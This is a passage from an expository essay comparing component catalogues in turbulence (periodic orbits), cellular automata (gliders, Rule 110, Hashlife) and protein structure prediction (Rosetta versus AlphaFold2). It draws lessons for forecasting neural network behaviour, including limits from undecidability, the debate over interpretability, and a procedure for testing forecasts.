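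The method gave an average torque of 1.2289, compared with 1.2288 in the simulation, and a variance about 3% too low. Wang and colleagues contrast this with earlier work in which the weights were tuned "a posteriori". They used simulations to find the orbits and to establish that the flow was nearly one-dimensional, but not to count visits. Their success depended on a complete catalogue, and they could tell it was complete only because the dynamics were so simple. Chandler and Kerswell doubted that a comparable scheme for listing orbits exists for turbulence in general. Without one, nobody can be sure that the catalogue includes every important orbit.

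### Carrying a catalogue to new conditions

Chandler and Kerswell hoped that researchers could collect orbits at one Reynolds number and use them at another, by following each orbit as the forcing changed and recalculating its weight from its new instability. In *Dynamical relevance of periodic orbits under increasing Reynolds number*, Cleary and Page (2025) tested the first part, following the orbits. They started with 174 orbits at Re = 40 and 151 at Re = 100, changed the Reynolds number in small steps, and recalculated each orbit at every step. They could follow some orbits beyond Re = 1,000.

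At each new Reynolds number, Cleary and Page refitted the weights to the true distribution of dissipation, which gave the old orbits the best possible chance of reproducing the flow. The average velocity profile remained accurate up to Re = 300, and errors in the fluctuations stayed around 10% or less. But away from the original Reynolds numbers, the reconstructions no longer captured rare high-dissipation states, because the orbits that represented them quickly moved outside the range that the turbulent flow visits. Above Re = 300, too few relevant orbits remained to attempt a reconstruction.

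As the Reynolds number rises, new orbits appear that are not continuations of old ones. Reweighting the existing entries cannot account for them. They need new entries, and only a fresh search can find them. Cleary and Page warn that forecasting statistics from orbits may quickly become impractical at higher Reynolds numbers, although they note that three-dimensional turbulence may behave differently.

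Their results also raise doubts about the instability rule. Doubling an orbit's instability was associated with a drop in fitted weight of about 63% at Re = 40, 14% at Re = 100 and 78% at Re = 200, whereas the rule predicts 50% every time. The evidence is indirect, because different combinations of orbits can fit the same distribution about equally well, so the fitted weights are not unique. Still, a rule that works at Re = 40 may not work elsewhere.

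Another approach is to calculate how the weights respond to a change in the transition probabilities. *Markov matrix perturbations to optimize dynamical and entropy functionals* (2025) does this for a model of turbulence with 17 orbits. In the three-orbit example, suppose new conditions raise the probability of moving from B to C from 0.1 to 0.2 and lower the probability of staying near B by the same amount. The weights become about 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18, average dissipation rises from 0.109 to 0.122, and the share of time with dissipation above 0.2 rises from 5% to 9%. The arithmetic is easy given the new transition probabilities, but finding them may require another simulation.

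A single long orbit would need no weights if it visited every kind of state in the right proportion. Lasagna and Burton (2026), in *Variational Newton-Krylov descent for periodic orbits of two-dimensional Kolmogorov flow*, found 183 orbits at Re = 40 with periods of up to 191 time units. The long orbits matched the statistics of the full flow about as well as a simulation of equal length would, but most missed the high-dissipation tail. Lasagna and Burton estimate that halving the typical distance between an orbit and the flow would take a period about 100 times longer.

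An ordinary simulation gives similar averages more easily. But researchers can calculate how a closed orbit's averages respond to a small change in conditions, whereas the standard calculation breaks down on an open chaotic path. Lasagna and Burton have not yet calculated this response for their orbits.

Conditions can also change because the system gets larger. In *Exact coherent structures as building blocks of turbulence on large domains*, Zhigunov and Page (2026) doubled the height of the square and built new solutions by stacking known orbits on top of each other or on smooth flow. Stacking worked because the two halves of the taller box interact only weakly most of the time. They also found some turbulent flows in which one half followed a known orbit for more than two periods while the other half did something else. These results suggest that entries from a small system can be reused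 in a larger one, but Zhigunov and Page did not assign weights or reconstruct any statistics.

### Weights for a library of network components

For a neural network, the weight on each entry would be how often that component is active while people are using the model. Suppose researchers have found that a model gives dangerous advice in 2% of replies when a feature for fictional settings is active and in 0.01% of other replies. If the feature is active on 1% of test prompts, the weighted sum predicts dangerous advice in 0.03% of replies. If users write fiction more often and the feature is active on 10% of their prompts, the true rate will be 0.21%. The forecast will be too low by a factor of seven even though both entries in the library are correct.

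Weighting the entries is harder for networks than for fluids in one way. The equations of a fluid and its forcing determine how often it visits each orbit, so it makes sense to look for a rule that derives the weights from the orbits. A network's parameters determine which inputs activate a feature, but not how often people will send those inputs. Developers have to estimate that frequency from past use or from assumptions about future users. They could also measure it early in deployment and update the forecast, much as Page and colleagues used a short run to reproduce the statistics of a longer one.

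Each snapshot of a flow has exactly one nearest orbit, whereas a network has many features active at once. How often each feature is active does not determine how often they occur together. Two features that are each active on 10% of prompts could coincide on anywhere from 0% to 10% of all prompts. If their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects, a forecast also needs weights for the combinations.

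A developer who cannot estimate the weights can still make conditional forecasts, as Lorenz suggested for climate. In the example, the rate of dangerous advice would be 0.11% if the feature were active on 5% of prompts and 0.41% if it were active on 20%. These figures assume that the two rates in the library stay the same when the mix of prompts changes. Many of Cleary and Page's orbits stopped being relevant as conditions changed, which is a reason to check that assumption.

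## Identifying what no catalogue can forecast

More entries and better weights can improve many forecasts, but even a complete catalogue could not answer some questions. This is true in the Game of Life because gliders move and collide so predictably that people can use them as signals in a computer built within the game, and no general method can predict everything a computer will do.

### Logic gates made of gliders

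Myreen and Carneiro (2025), in *GOL in GOL in HOL*, explain how a stream of gliders or other spaceships can carry bits. At regular intervals a ship is either present, which stands for 1, or absent, which stands for 0. A glider gun supplies an unbroken stream of 1s. If two streams cross so that ships that meet destroy each other, a ship in stream a survives only where stream b has a gap. The surviving stream is therefore "a and not b", and this one reaction is enough for two gates:

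- **NOT:** Cross stream b with a gun's stream. A ship from the gun survives only where b has a gap.
- **AND:** Make "not b" as above, then cross it with a. A ship from a survives only where "not b" has a gap, which is where b has a ship.

| a | b | not b | a after crossing "not b" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Any logic circuit can be built from NOT and AND gates if its wires can cross. Myreen and Carneiro used gates by Nicholas Carlini, who spaced the ships 60 ticks apart instead of 30 so that two streams can cross undamaged. From these gates they built a square of 3,150 by 3,150 cells that behaves like a single Life cell. A loop of ships stores the cell's state, adders count its live neighbors, and a clock signal circling the edge triggers each update. Copies of this square, laid side by side, run the Game of Life inside the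 Game of Life.

They used HOL4, a program that checks proofs, to prove that the design works. As one step, they proved that two patterns evolve independently for a tick if no cell lies in or next to both. This let them verify each gate separately and then combine the results, much as a cataloguer hopes to study motifs one at a time.

Conway proved in 1982 that Life can contain a universal computer, which can run any program given enough time and memory. According to LifeWiki's *Universal computer*, Paul Rendell built a pattern in 2000 that works as a Turing machine. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer, in which a control unit reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape.

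### Cook's proof for Rule 110

Rule 110 is far simpler than Life. It runs on a single row of cells, where a 0 becomes 1 if the cell to its right is 1, and a 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbors are 1. Wolfram conjectured in 1985 that it was universal, and Cook proved it in *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata*.

The proof goes through a very simple kind of computer called a cyclic tag system. It has a tape of Ys and Ns and a list of strings that it uses in rotation. At each step it removes the first symbol on the tape. If that symbol was Y, it adds the current string to the end of the tape, and if it was N, it adds nothing. Here is a run with the list "YN, N":

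| Step | Tape | Current string | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Y | YN | remove Y, add YN |
| 2 | YN | N | remove Y, add N |
| 3 | NN | YN | remove N, add nothing |
| 4 | N | N | remove N, add nothing |

The tape is now empty, so the run ends. Other lists keep the run going forever, and with a suitable list the system can simulate any Turing machine.

In Rule 110, all the parts are groups of gliders. The middle of the starting row holds the tape. Gliders arriving from the right carry the list of strings, and each string meets the next symbol on the tape. A collision with an N destroys the string, while a collision with a Y lets it cross to the far end of the tape, where other gliders arriving from the left turn it into new symbols.

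*A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (Cook, 2009) gives a procedure for converting any Turing machine into a starting row. The sequence 01101001101000 eventually appears in that row's evolution if and only if the machine halts. These starting rows contain repeating blocks, which in one example are each more than 3,000 cells wide, according to Wolfram Science. The blocks must repeat forever in both directions, and Esolang's *Rule 110* notes that nobody knows whether the rule is universal without such a background.

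### Why no catalogue can settle every fate

Suppose a program H could correctly determine whether any given program would eventually stop. Someone could then write a program that runs H on its own code, loops forever if H outputs "stops", and stops if H outputs "runs forever". H would be wrong about this program either way, so H cannot exist.

This result carries over to Life because a pattern can run any program. The pattern can be built to send a glider down a certain empty lane only if the program stops. A method that always determined whether the glider would appear would do the job of H, which is impossible. This rules out any catalogue with instructions for using it, however many entries it has. Even a complete record of collisions isn't enough, because we can understand every collision in the computer without knowing what the whole pattern will eventually do. *Explaining Emergence*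 (2023) gives a similar result for whether a pattern will die out.

The limit applies only to questions about an unlimited future. Anyone can find the state after a million ticks by running the rules. Someone who keeps running them will eventually see the glider if it ever appears, but until then they have no general way to tell whether it will.

The result also rules out only a method that works for every pattern. People can still settle particular cases, and sometimes prove facts about all patterns at once. In *The Ultimate Fate of Life Is Not Shared*, Gan, Li and Zhu (2026) found two finite patterns that can each appear after any number of ticks, but never together on the same plane, however far apart. They proved that if the first pattern is present now, it must also have been present at the same place two ticks ago, four ticks ago and so on, within a vertical strip of cells with required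 values. The strip gets longer at both ends the further back they trace it. The second pattern is the first one turned through 90 degrees, so it requires a horizontal strip. Far enough back, the two strips would have to cross, and they require different values for the same cell.

### Four different limits

Undecidability, the limit just described, is one of several obstacles to prediction that are easy to confuse.

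| Limit | What it rules out | Does it remain if the starting state is known exactly? |
|---|---|---|
| Undecidability | a method that answers a question about the unlimited future for every starting state | yes |
| Computational irreducibility | finding the state after t steps faster than by running them | yes |
| P-completeness | very large speedups from using many processors at once (probably) | yes |
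| Sensitivity to initial conditions | detailed long-range forecasts from imperfect measurements | no |

Wolfram introduced the idea of computational irreducibility. Israeli and Goldenfeld's *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* defines a system as irreducible if no method finds its state after, say, a million steps faster than working through all million. Rule 90, a cellular automaton in which a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbors is 1, is reducible. After 1,024 steps, a cell is 1 if exactly one of the two cells 1,024 places away from it was 1 at the start, so those two cells are enough to predict it. No such formula exists for an irreducible rule, although shortcuts can still exist for particular patterns. Wolfram's *What Can We Learn about Engineering and Innovation from Half a Century* describes people who build patterns in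 the Game of Life as looking for "islands of reducibility", and the glider is one of these.

P-completeness concerns how much parallel processing can speed up a computation. Finding one cell of Rule 110 after t steps by direct simulation takes t² updates, or a million for 1,000 steps. With about 2,000 processors, each handling one cell, the same job takes 1,000 rounds. *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110* (Neary and Woods, 2006) showed that if even more processors, connected in any way, could finish in a number of rounds that grows only like a power of log t, then every problem that one processor can solve in a reasonable time would allow a similar speedup. Most complexity theorists doubt that such a speedup is always possible. The proof needed a more efficient way to run Turing machines in Rule 110, since Cook's original version was exponentially slow. P-completeness does not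 imply irreducibility, because some method might still find the cell on a single processor with far fewer than t² updates.

### How error growth sets a horizon

Sensitivity to initial conditions limits forecasts in a way that can be calculated. If a small error doubles every D days, an error that starts at size e reaches the largest tolerable size E after

T = D × log₂(E / e)

If errors double every three days, which is within the range Lorenz gave for weather, an initial error of 1% of the tolerable size reaches that size in 3 × log₂(100), or about 20 days. Measuring ten times more accurately extends this horizon to about 30 days, and a hundred times more accurately to about 40. Each tenfold improvement in accuracy adds the same 10 days.

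Observing finer detail extends a forecast less if errors grow faster in smaller motions, as they do in the atmosphere. Suppose an error takes eight days to spread from medium-sized weather systems to the largest ones, four days to reach the medium-sized ones from the next size down, and half as long at each further step down in size. A forecaster who observes ever finer detail can look ahead 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 + … days, but the total never reaches 16.

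If someone knows every cell of a Life pattern, measurement error doesn't limit how far ahead they can predict it, but some questions about its long-term behaviour are still undecidable. Weather forecasts for a fixed date are limited by measurement error, but undecidability would not prevent them if we had perfect measurements and unlimited computing power.

### Coarse descriptions of irreducible systems

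Israeli and Goldenfeld argue, against the pessimism about irreducible systems, that people rarely need every detail. They tested this on the 256 elementary automata, which include Rule 110 and in which each cell's next value depends only on its own current value and those of its two neighbors. They grouped cells into blocks of N, gave each block a coarse value, and looked for a rule that predicts the coarse values N steps later. Such a rule exists only if any two rows with the same coarse values now also have the same coarse values N steps later. This is the lumpability condition for a deterministic system. They found a coarse description for 240 of the 256 automata, though some of these descriptions were trivial.

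Rule 146 is a good example because its output looks random. A cell becomes 1 if it and its neighbors read 111, 100 or 001. The coarse description groups cells into blocks of three and gives a block the value 1 only if all three cells are 1. Three 1s in a row can only come from five 1s in a row one step earlier, those five from seven, and those seven from nine. A block is therefore all 1s after three steps only if it and both neighboring blocks were all 1s at the start, which is the update rule of a much simpler automaton, Rule 128. If the longest run of 1s in a starting row has 101 cells, it loses one cell at each end per step, so no run of three or more 1s will exist from step 50 onward. This forecast requires no simulation, but it doesn't predict anything else about the row.

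Nobody has proved that Rule 146 is irreducible. Rule 110 was the only elementary automaton that Israeli and Goldenfeld regarded as proven irreducible, and its simplest coarse description establishes only that the sequence 01010 can never appear after the start, which is of little use. Coarse questions are also not necessarily easy. No method can always determine whether Cook's 14-cell sequence will appear, even though 01010 can be ruled out immediately.

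The approach has been much more successful for fluids. *Prediction* (2010) points out that a fluid's temperature can be predictable even though the path of a single molecule becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. Researchers have to establish whether a useful coarse description exists separately for each system and each question.

### Skipping ahead with Hashlife

Exact shortcuts are also possible when a system repeats itself. Gosper (1984), in *Exploiting Regularities in Large Cellular Spaces*, described an algorithm, now called Hashlife, that in effect compiles its own catalogue as it runs:

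1. It divides the plane into squares, each made of four smaller ones, and stores every distinct square only once.
2. For each stored square, it records what the central part will become. An 8-by-8 square, for example, determines its central 4-by-4 square two ticks later, because outside influences move inward by only one cell per tick.
3. It combines the results of small squares to get those of larger ones. Each doubling of the width also doubles the number of ticks skipped, so a 256-by-256 square gives a result 64 ticks ahead.
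4. When a square turns up again, at any place or time, it looks up the stored result.

In *An Algorithm for Compressing Space and Time*, Rokicki (2006) used Hashlife to run the breeder, a pattern that keeps building new glider guns, for a trillion ticks. Counting the final population of about 1.3 × 10²¹ live cells took less than a second.

Hashlife does little to speed up the simulation of disordered patterns. An 8-by-8 square can have 2⁶⁴, or about 18 quintillion, different contents, so large squares in a disordered region rarely recur. The program then stores many results that it never reuses, and can be slower than ordinary simulation. Hashlife also can't overcome undecidability. Gosper noted that a growing pattern might never become regular or die out, so its fate could remain unknown indefinitely.

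The second step depends on a property that transformers lack. An attention head can bring in information from any earlier position in the text, so what comes before a phrase can affect how even the central part of the phrase is processed.

### Which limits reach neural networks

A single forward pass, in which a transformer computes the probabilities for one next token, always ends after a fixed number of operations, so undecidability does not apply to the pass. It also does not apply to questions about prompts and replies of limited length, because there are finitely many of them and someone could in principle test them all, though in practice there are far too many.

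A model working as an agent is closer to the general case because it reads its own earlier output, stores notes in files and runs programs. With unlimited time and memory, such a system can be a universal computer. Suppose a user asks an agent to run a program and send a message when it stops. No method can determine for every program whether the agent will send the message, even if researchers understand every component of the model.

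Real agents have limited time and memory, so in principle developers can answer any question about what an agent will do by letting it run to its limit. For some tasks there may be no quicker way. But universality doesn't prove that these hard cases are common, only that they exist. Random soups in the Game of Life usually settle into familiar debris, while patterns that work as computers have to be built carefully. Many safety questions don't depend on the behaviour that is hard to predict. For example, developers may be able to predict whether an agent will ask for permission before running a program even when they can't predict the program's result.

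Agents can also have a forecast horizon. Random token choices or small differences in what the agent reads can make two runs of the same task diverge. If the chance of this is 2% at each step, the chance that the runs are still identical after n steps is 0.98ⁿ, which is about 50% after 34 steps and 13% after 100. A forecast of the exact sequence of actions would fail quickly, though the runs could still end in the same outcome.

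### The complexity objection

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an AI Frontiers article, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) object to explaining models by their components at all. They argue that neural networks are complex systems, in which countless weak interactions produce behavior that the parts do not show separately. Meteorologists don't track molecules, and psychologists don't explain a decision neuron by neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott also doubt that anyone can reduce terabytes of weights to an explanation short enough to understand. If that were possible, they suggest, the model itself could probably be much smaller. A short explanation would also leave out unusual cases, where the risks often lie.

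Hendrycks and Hiscott support this with the field's record. A 2020 study found that saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly matter most, barely changed when researchers replaced some of a network's layers with random values. In a 2021 study of the language model BERT, a neuron that seemed to have a clear meaning responded to quite different sentences in another dataset. Tracing how the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla did one task took months, and the explanation worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders lower priority in 2025, after the autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, which they have used themselves. It starts from patterns of activity across many neurons and uses them to detect or change traits such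 as honesty.

Defenders of interpretability reply that much of the field already works above the level of single neurons. A feature is also a pattern across many neurons, so the two approaches are closer than the article implies. Sharkey and colleagues agree that current methods need conceptual and practical improvements, but they treat the shortcomings as problems to solve rather than reasons to give up. Amodei, the Anthropic chief executive whose optimism the article disputes, had pointed to research in which interpretability helped people understand the patterns AI finds in DNA and protein sequences. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) calls for closer scrutiny of the field's assumptions about what counts as an explanation.

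The argument about size is weaker than it looks, because an explanation doesn't have to replace the model. The rule table of sync5 takes only 128 bits, less than the catalogue of its particles, but the catalogue is useful because it answers a particular question with less work. An account of why a model refuses certain requests could be short because it wouldn't have to cover everything else the model can do.

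The point about unusual cases is harder to answer. Catalogues of turbulent flow missed rare bursts, and feature dictionaries missed rarely mentioned places. But representation engineering has the same weakness. Researchers who identify a direction for honesty from a set of examples have also summarized those examples, so they have to check whether it works on others.

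## Comparing a catalogue with a predictor that needs none: protein structure

Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that a list of parts is the best way to predict a complex system. Protein structure prediction allows a direct comparison between methods with and without such a list. From the late 1990s, one of the leading methods for difficult proteins assembled its predictions from a library of small structural fragments. In 2020, a neural network with no such library beat it by a wide margin.

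A protein is a chain of amino acids, often hundreds long, that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. The amino acids come in 20 standard types, and their order along the chain largely determines the shape. Simulating the forces on every atom would in principle predict the shape, but according to *Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction*, such simulations can handle only proteins of fewer than about 100 amino acids, which excludes 90% of natural proteins.

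### Motifs, folds and Chothia's estimate

Proteins have motifs at several scales. A sequence motif is a short pattern of amino acids within one molecule, unlike the wiring patterns of gene networks. The P-loop, for example, is a glycine, any four amino acids, another glycine, a lysine, and a serine or threonine. It often marks a place where a protein binds ATP, the cell's energy carrier. Local structural motifs include the helix, the strand (a stretched-out segment that can lie beside others to form a sheet) and the hairpin (two neighboring strands joined by a tight turn). A fold is the arrangement of helices and strands in a whole domain, a compact unit that can usually fold by itself.

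In 1992 the biologist Cyrus Chothia estimated that about a thousand families cover most proteins. *The history of the CATH structural classification of protein domains* explains that he compared the number of known families with the share of all known sequences they accounted for. If 100 families accounted for a tenth of sequences, and the others were of similar size, there would be 1,000 in total. Such an estimate is too low if researchers find the large families first, because the remaining families are then smaller and more numerous than it assumes.

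The count of folds did level off near Chothia's figure. Two catalogues of protein domains, SCOP and CATH, listed 1,283 and 1,084 folds in 2007, according to *Systematic comparison of SCOP and CATH*. In *Tracing Evolution Through Protein Structures*, Bordin, Sillitoe and colleagues (2021) wrote that there may be as few as 1,300 folds. More than 30% of classified domains had one of the nine most common folds.

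Later totals are much higher, partly because they count different things. *Piecing Together the History of Protein Folds From a Fragmented Evolutionary Record* gives a total of up to 7,000 folds in experimentally determined structures, but its largest figures are for CATH superfamilies (6,573) and SCOP families (5,936), which are narrower groups than folds. It also cites about 7,000 additional folds found among structures predicted by AlphaFold, the neural network described below.

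The rate of discovery depends on where people look, as it does in the Game of Life. *The CATH Hierarchy Revisited* reports that only about 1% of the distinct structures that conventional laboratories solved in 2004 had a new fold. For structural genomics projects, which sought out less familiar proteins, the figure was 3%.

### How Rosetta assembles fragments

Even a protein with a new fold consists largely of familiar short pieces, because a short stretch of sequence tends to take one of a few shapes. James Bowie and David Eisenberg used this fact in 1994 to build models of small helical proteins from pieces of known ones. David Baker's group developed the idea into the program Rosetta in 1997, as *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem* recounts. Rosetta's classic procedure works roughly as follows:

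1. **Choose fragments.** For each stretch of nine or three amino acids in the target, the program searches solved structures for stretches with a similar sequence pattern and the helices or strands it expects there. The version described in *Enhancing fragment-based protein structure prediction by customising fragment cardinality* searches 16,801 structures and typically keeps 25 nine-unit and 200 three-unit fragments per position.
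2. **Swap one in.** The program picks a position at random and gives the chain the backbone angles of one of the fragments for that position.
3. **Score the result.** An energy function rates the whole shape. It favors compact shapes with well-paired strands and penalizes atoms that overlap.
4. **Accept or reject.** The program keeps any swap that lowers the energy. If a swap raises the energy by ΔE, the program keeps it with probability e^(−ΔE/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls during the run. An increase of 2 has a 37% chance of acceptance when T = 2, but only 2% when T = 0.5. The search can therefore escape from poor shapes early on and settle later.
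5. **Refine.** Early rounds treat each amino acid's side chain as a single ball, and later ones include every atom.

The program repeats this many times from different random choices and selects among the resulting models.

The library makes the search much smaller. If each of 99 amino acids could take just three shapes, the chain would have 3⁹⁹, or about 10⁴⁷, possible arrangements. If we cut the chain into 11 separate stretches of nine, with 25 candidates for each, there are 25¹¹, or about 2 × 10¹⁵. (Rosetta's stretches overlap, so this is only an illustration.)

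The library supplied plausible local shapes but no rules for how they interact. It could show that two stretches of the protein were probably strands, but not whether they lay side by side after folding. Rosetta relied on its energy function to determine that. *AlphaFold2 in biomedical research* lists two main drawbacks of Rosetta: the search can miss the best arrangement of a large protein, and the simplified energy function loses detail.

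Recent evidence also suggests that such scores are poor measures of accuracy. In *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), AI coding agents predicted protein structures without specialized neural networks. When an agent made two attempts at a protein, feedback from Rosetta and a traditional model of atomic forces identified the better one barely more often than guessing would. The two attempts may often have been similar, which would make choosing between them harder than telling a right fold from a wrong one.

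### Scores before and after AlphaFold2

The field has unusually good records of its accuracy because of CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994. Organizers collect proteins whose structures are not yet public, teams predict the structures from the proteins' sequences, and assessors score the predictions without knowing who made them. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) explains that some successes reported before CASP may have involved proteins whose structures the predictors already knew.

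The main score, GDT-TS, measures how closely the predicted and actual structures match when one is laid over the other:

GDT-TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

Here P₁ is the percentage of amino acids within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a meter) of their true position, P₂ the percentage within 2, and so on. If the four percentages are 40, 60, 80 and 100, the score is 70. As a rough guide, Lupas and colleagues say that a score of about 20 means the model is largely random, 50 means the overall arrangement is right, and above 95 means the model is as accurate as one built from experimental data.

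For the hardest proteins, the best models scored around 40 before 2018 and over 60 that year, when leading teams began using deep learning to predict distances within the protein. Rosetta, the best method in 2016 for proteins without a known relative, came fifth in 2018, the year the first version of DeepMind's AlphaFold entered the contest. In 2020 AlphaFold2 reached a median score of 92.4 across all targets. It usually scored above 80 even on the hardest ones, where the next-best models scored below 60.

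*Protein Structure Prediction* compares the 2020 entries on another scale, the TM-score, which runs from 0 to 1. A score above 0.5 usually means the fold is right.

| Entry | All 87 targets | 22 targets with an obvious template | 23 targets with no template |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold2 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Baker's group | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Rosetta server | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.38 |

A template is a solved structure of a related protein. Baker's group had also adopted deep learning by 2020, so the table does not isolate the effect of fragments. A method that relied on fragments alone would probably have done worse.

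Lupas and colleagues had spent almost a decade failing to solve the structure of a membrane protein from their X-ray data. Of the teams' models, only AlphaFold2's was accurate enough to solve it.

### What the network learned from the databases

AlphaFold2 uses evidence about the long-range contacts that the fragment library left out. Related proteins in different species usually have the same fold but differ in sequence. If the amino acid at position 75 tends to be smaller when the one at position 20 is larger than usual, the two positions probably touch, with one change making room for the other. Early attempts to use such correlations were unreliable because two positions can also be correlated indirectly, through a third position. From around 2010, methods that analyzed all pairs of positions together could separate direct from indirect correlations much better.

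AlphaFold2 takes an alignment of related sequences as input and learns which of them to use and how to turn them into a structure. DeepMind trained the whole network together to make the final structure accurate, so nobody had to specify fragments or an energy function by hand. The network stores information about recurring shapes in its weights rather than in a catalogue.

The network still depends on decades of data collection. In 2021 the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of solved structures, held about 170,000 entries, and the sequence database UniProt held more than 200 million. Lupas and colleagues consider the basic prediction problem solved for most proteins, but only when the program has access to both kinds of database.

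Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) report in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* that deep learning was still no better than traditional methods at predicting RNA structures in the 2024 contest. They think the main reason is probably that the archive contains far fewer RNA structures than protein structures, although RNA may also be inherently harder to predict.

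Zheng and colleagues' agents also depended heavily on the databases. The best one, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 56.9 on GDT-TS with them and a near-random 24.1 without them. This model had probably already learned from many protein sequences. *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale* (Tu, 2026) found that the model could predict the next amino acid in little-studied proteins but not in shuffled versions of them.

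### Is the catalogue obsolete?

This history can be read as showing that explicit catalogues are a stage that learned predictors surpass. Fragments and energy functions reflected what people thought was important, and Lupas and colleagues suspect that removing this human bias was one reason for AlphaFold2's success. Nearly all the successful methods in the 2024 contest used some version of AlphaFold. General-purpose models are also starting to design proteins. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that the models designed proteins using reasoning and code, and that laboratory tests found evidence of binding across five targets.

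The other reading, that careful curation made the learned predictor possible, is clearly true of the archive of protein structures. But AlphaFold2 learned from the individual structures in that archive and did not need a catalogue that sorted them into a thousand folds. The history therefore supports collecting accurate, standardized examples more strongly than it supports naming and classifying what they have in common.

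Catalogues are still useful for other purposes, including explaining the predictors. Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) used the hairpin to study three folding networks, ESMFold, OpenFold and Boltz-1. The hairpin is a well-defined motif, so they had a clear outcome to look for. They copied internal activity from a run on a protein with a hairpin into a run on a helical protein, then checked whether the network now predicted a hairpin. It did when they copied information about the sequence in the early part of the network, or information about pairs of positions in a later part.

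Fragments can help design proteins not found in nature. In 2003 Baker's group used Rosetta and its fragment library to design Top7, a protein of 93 amino acids whose fold had never been seen. Many designers now use neural networks, which can learn from predicted structures as well as measured ones. *Scaling Atomistic Protein Binder Design with Generative Pretraining and Test-Time Compute* (2026) found that a training set created with AlphaFold2-type models improved the design of proteins that bind to a chosen target. The improvement remained when two other predictors were used to evaluate the designs.

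Records of normal local geometry also help catch errors. The program MolProbity flags overlapping atoms and angles that rarely occur in well-determined structures. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that predictions tended to disagree more with experimental structures that scored badly on this check. In such cases the experiment may be at fault, and the catalogue and the predictor give separate reasons to re-examine the structure.

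### Where learned predictors still fail

A new protein may resemble related proteins in a network's training data. In the 2024 contest, Yuan and colleagues found that at least one team got the fold right for every single-domain target. Failures were more common when the usual evidence was missing or misleading.

One target was an artificially shortened piece of a viral protein. Most models showed one segment as a long helix, which is probably its shape in the full protein, but in the experiment the segment folded back and joined a sheet. Predictors also struggled with antibodies attached to their targets, probably because the two proteins have not evolved together and so lack correlated changes. Kryshtafovych and colleagues singled out one team's results on these complexes as impressive, but that team still scored poorly on three of eight.

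Fold-switching proteins, which can take two different structures, provide the best evidence that AlphaFold sometimes relies on memory. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (2026) reports about 300,000 predictions for 92 such proteins whose alternative structures were in the training data. The success rate was 35% for these proteins and one out of seven for proteins outside the training data. This comparison is weak evidence by itself, because a method with a true success rate of 35% would get at most one of seven right about 23% of the time.

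A retraining experiment is more convincing. *Fold-switching Proteins* (2025) reports that AlphaFold2 predicted a helical form of the protein RfaH, but predicted a sheet after researchers removed the helical structure from the training data and retrained the network. The original prediction had therefore depended on a single training example. CFold, a version of the network that other researchers trained without alternative structures, consistently failed on fold-switching proteins whose second form it had not seen.

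These weaknesses could persist if experiments avoid unfamiliar proteins. An economic study by Mohnen and others found that after AlphaFold2's release, structures from new protein families and with new folds became less common, while new conformations of known proteins became more common. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) describes a large new atlas of structures predicted by the network ESMFold2. Predictions can fill a catalogue quickly, but the entries for unfamiliar proteins most need experimental checks.

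### Choosing the right comparison

In 2016 Rosetta was the best method for the hardest proteins, and comparing it with random guesses or its own earlier versions would have made fragments look like a clear success. Four years later, a neural network that used no fragment library did far better. Researchers should therefore compare a catalogue's forecasts with those of the best available predictor that doesn't use one.

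Protein researchers already do something similar. *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* treats the public AlphaFold3 server as the baseline for all predictions in the 2024 contest, because every team could use it. If a new method scores 90 and the server scores 89, the method adds one point. The equivalent baseline for the particle models of cellular automata and the orbits of turbulent flow is direct simulation. For a library of network components, it includes testing the model's behavior.

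A comparison should give the catalogue and the predictor the same information, since the databases alone added more than 30 points to the score of Zheng and colleagues' best agent. It should also report results for familiar and unfamiliar cases separately, because a single average would hide the difference between them. In the 2020 contest, AlphaFold2 led the Rosetta server by 0.13 on targets with an obvious template and by 0.46 on those with none.

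An explicit catalogue may still be part of the best method when there are too few examples to train a strong predictor. Vfold, the group that best predicted RNA structures in 2024, combined deep learning with a traditional method, and Vfold programs have long assembled RNA structures from motifs found in solved ones.

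## Testing forecasts of neural network behavior

The protein prediction contest could settle arguments because every team submitted its prediction before seeing the structure. Researchers studying neural network components rarely commit to predictions in advance. In their November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues report that studies often present hand-picked examples, leave out failures, and lack adequate comparisons with simpler methods such as behavioral tests.

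### A test procedure

A fair test of a library has four steps:

1. **Fix the forecast.** Write down a probability for each case before anyone observes the outcome.
2. **Use new cases.** Choose inputs or models that played no part in building the library.
3. **Score with a proper rule.** Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe.
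4. **Score baselines on the same cases.** The baselines should ignore the model's internals. They might use the overall rate of the behavior, the model's replies to similar prompts, or facts about how developers trained it.

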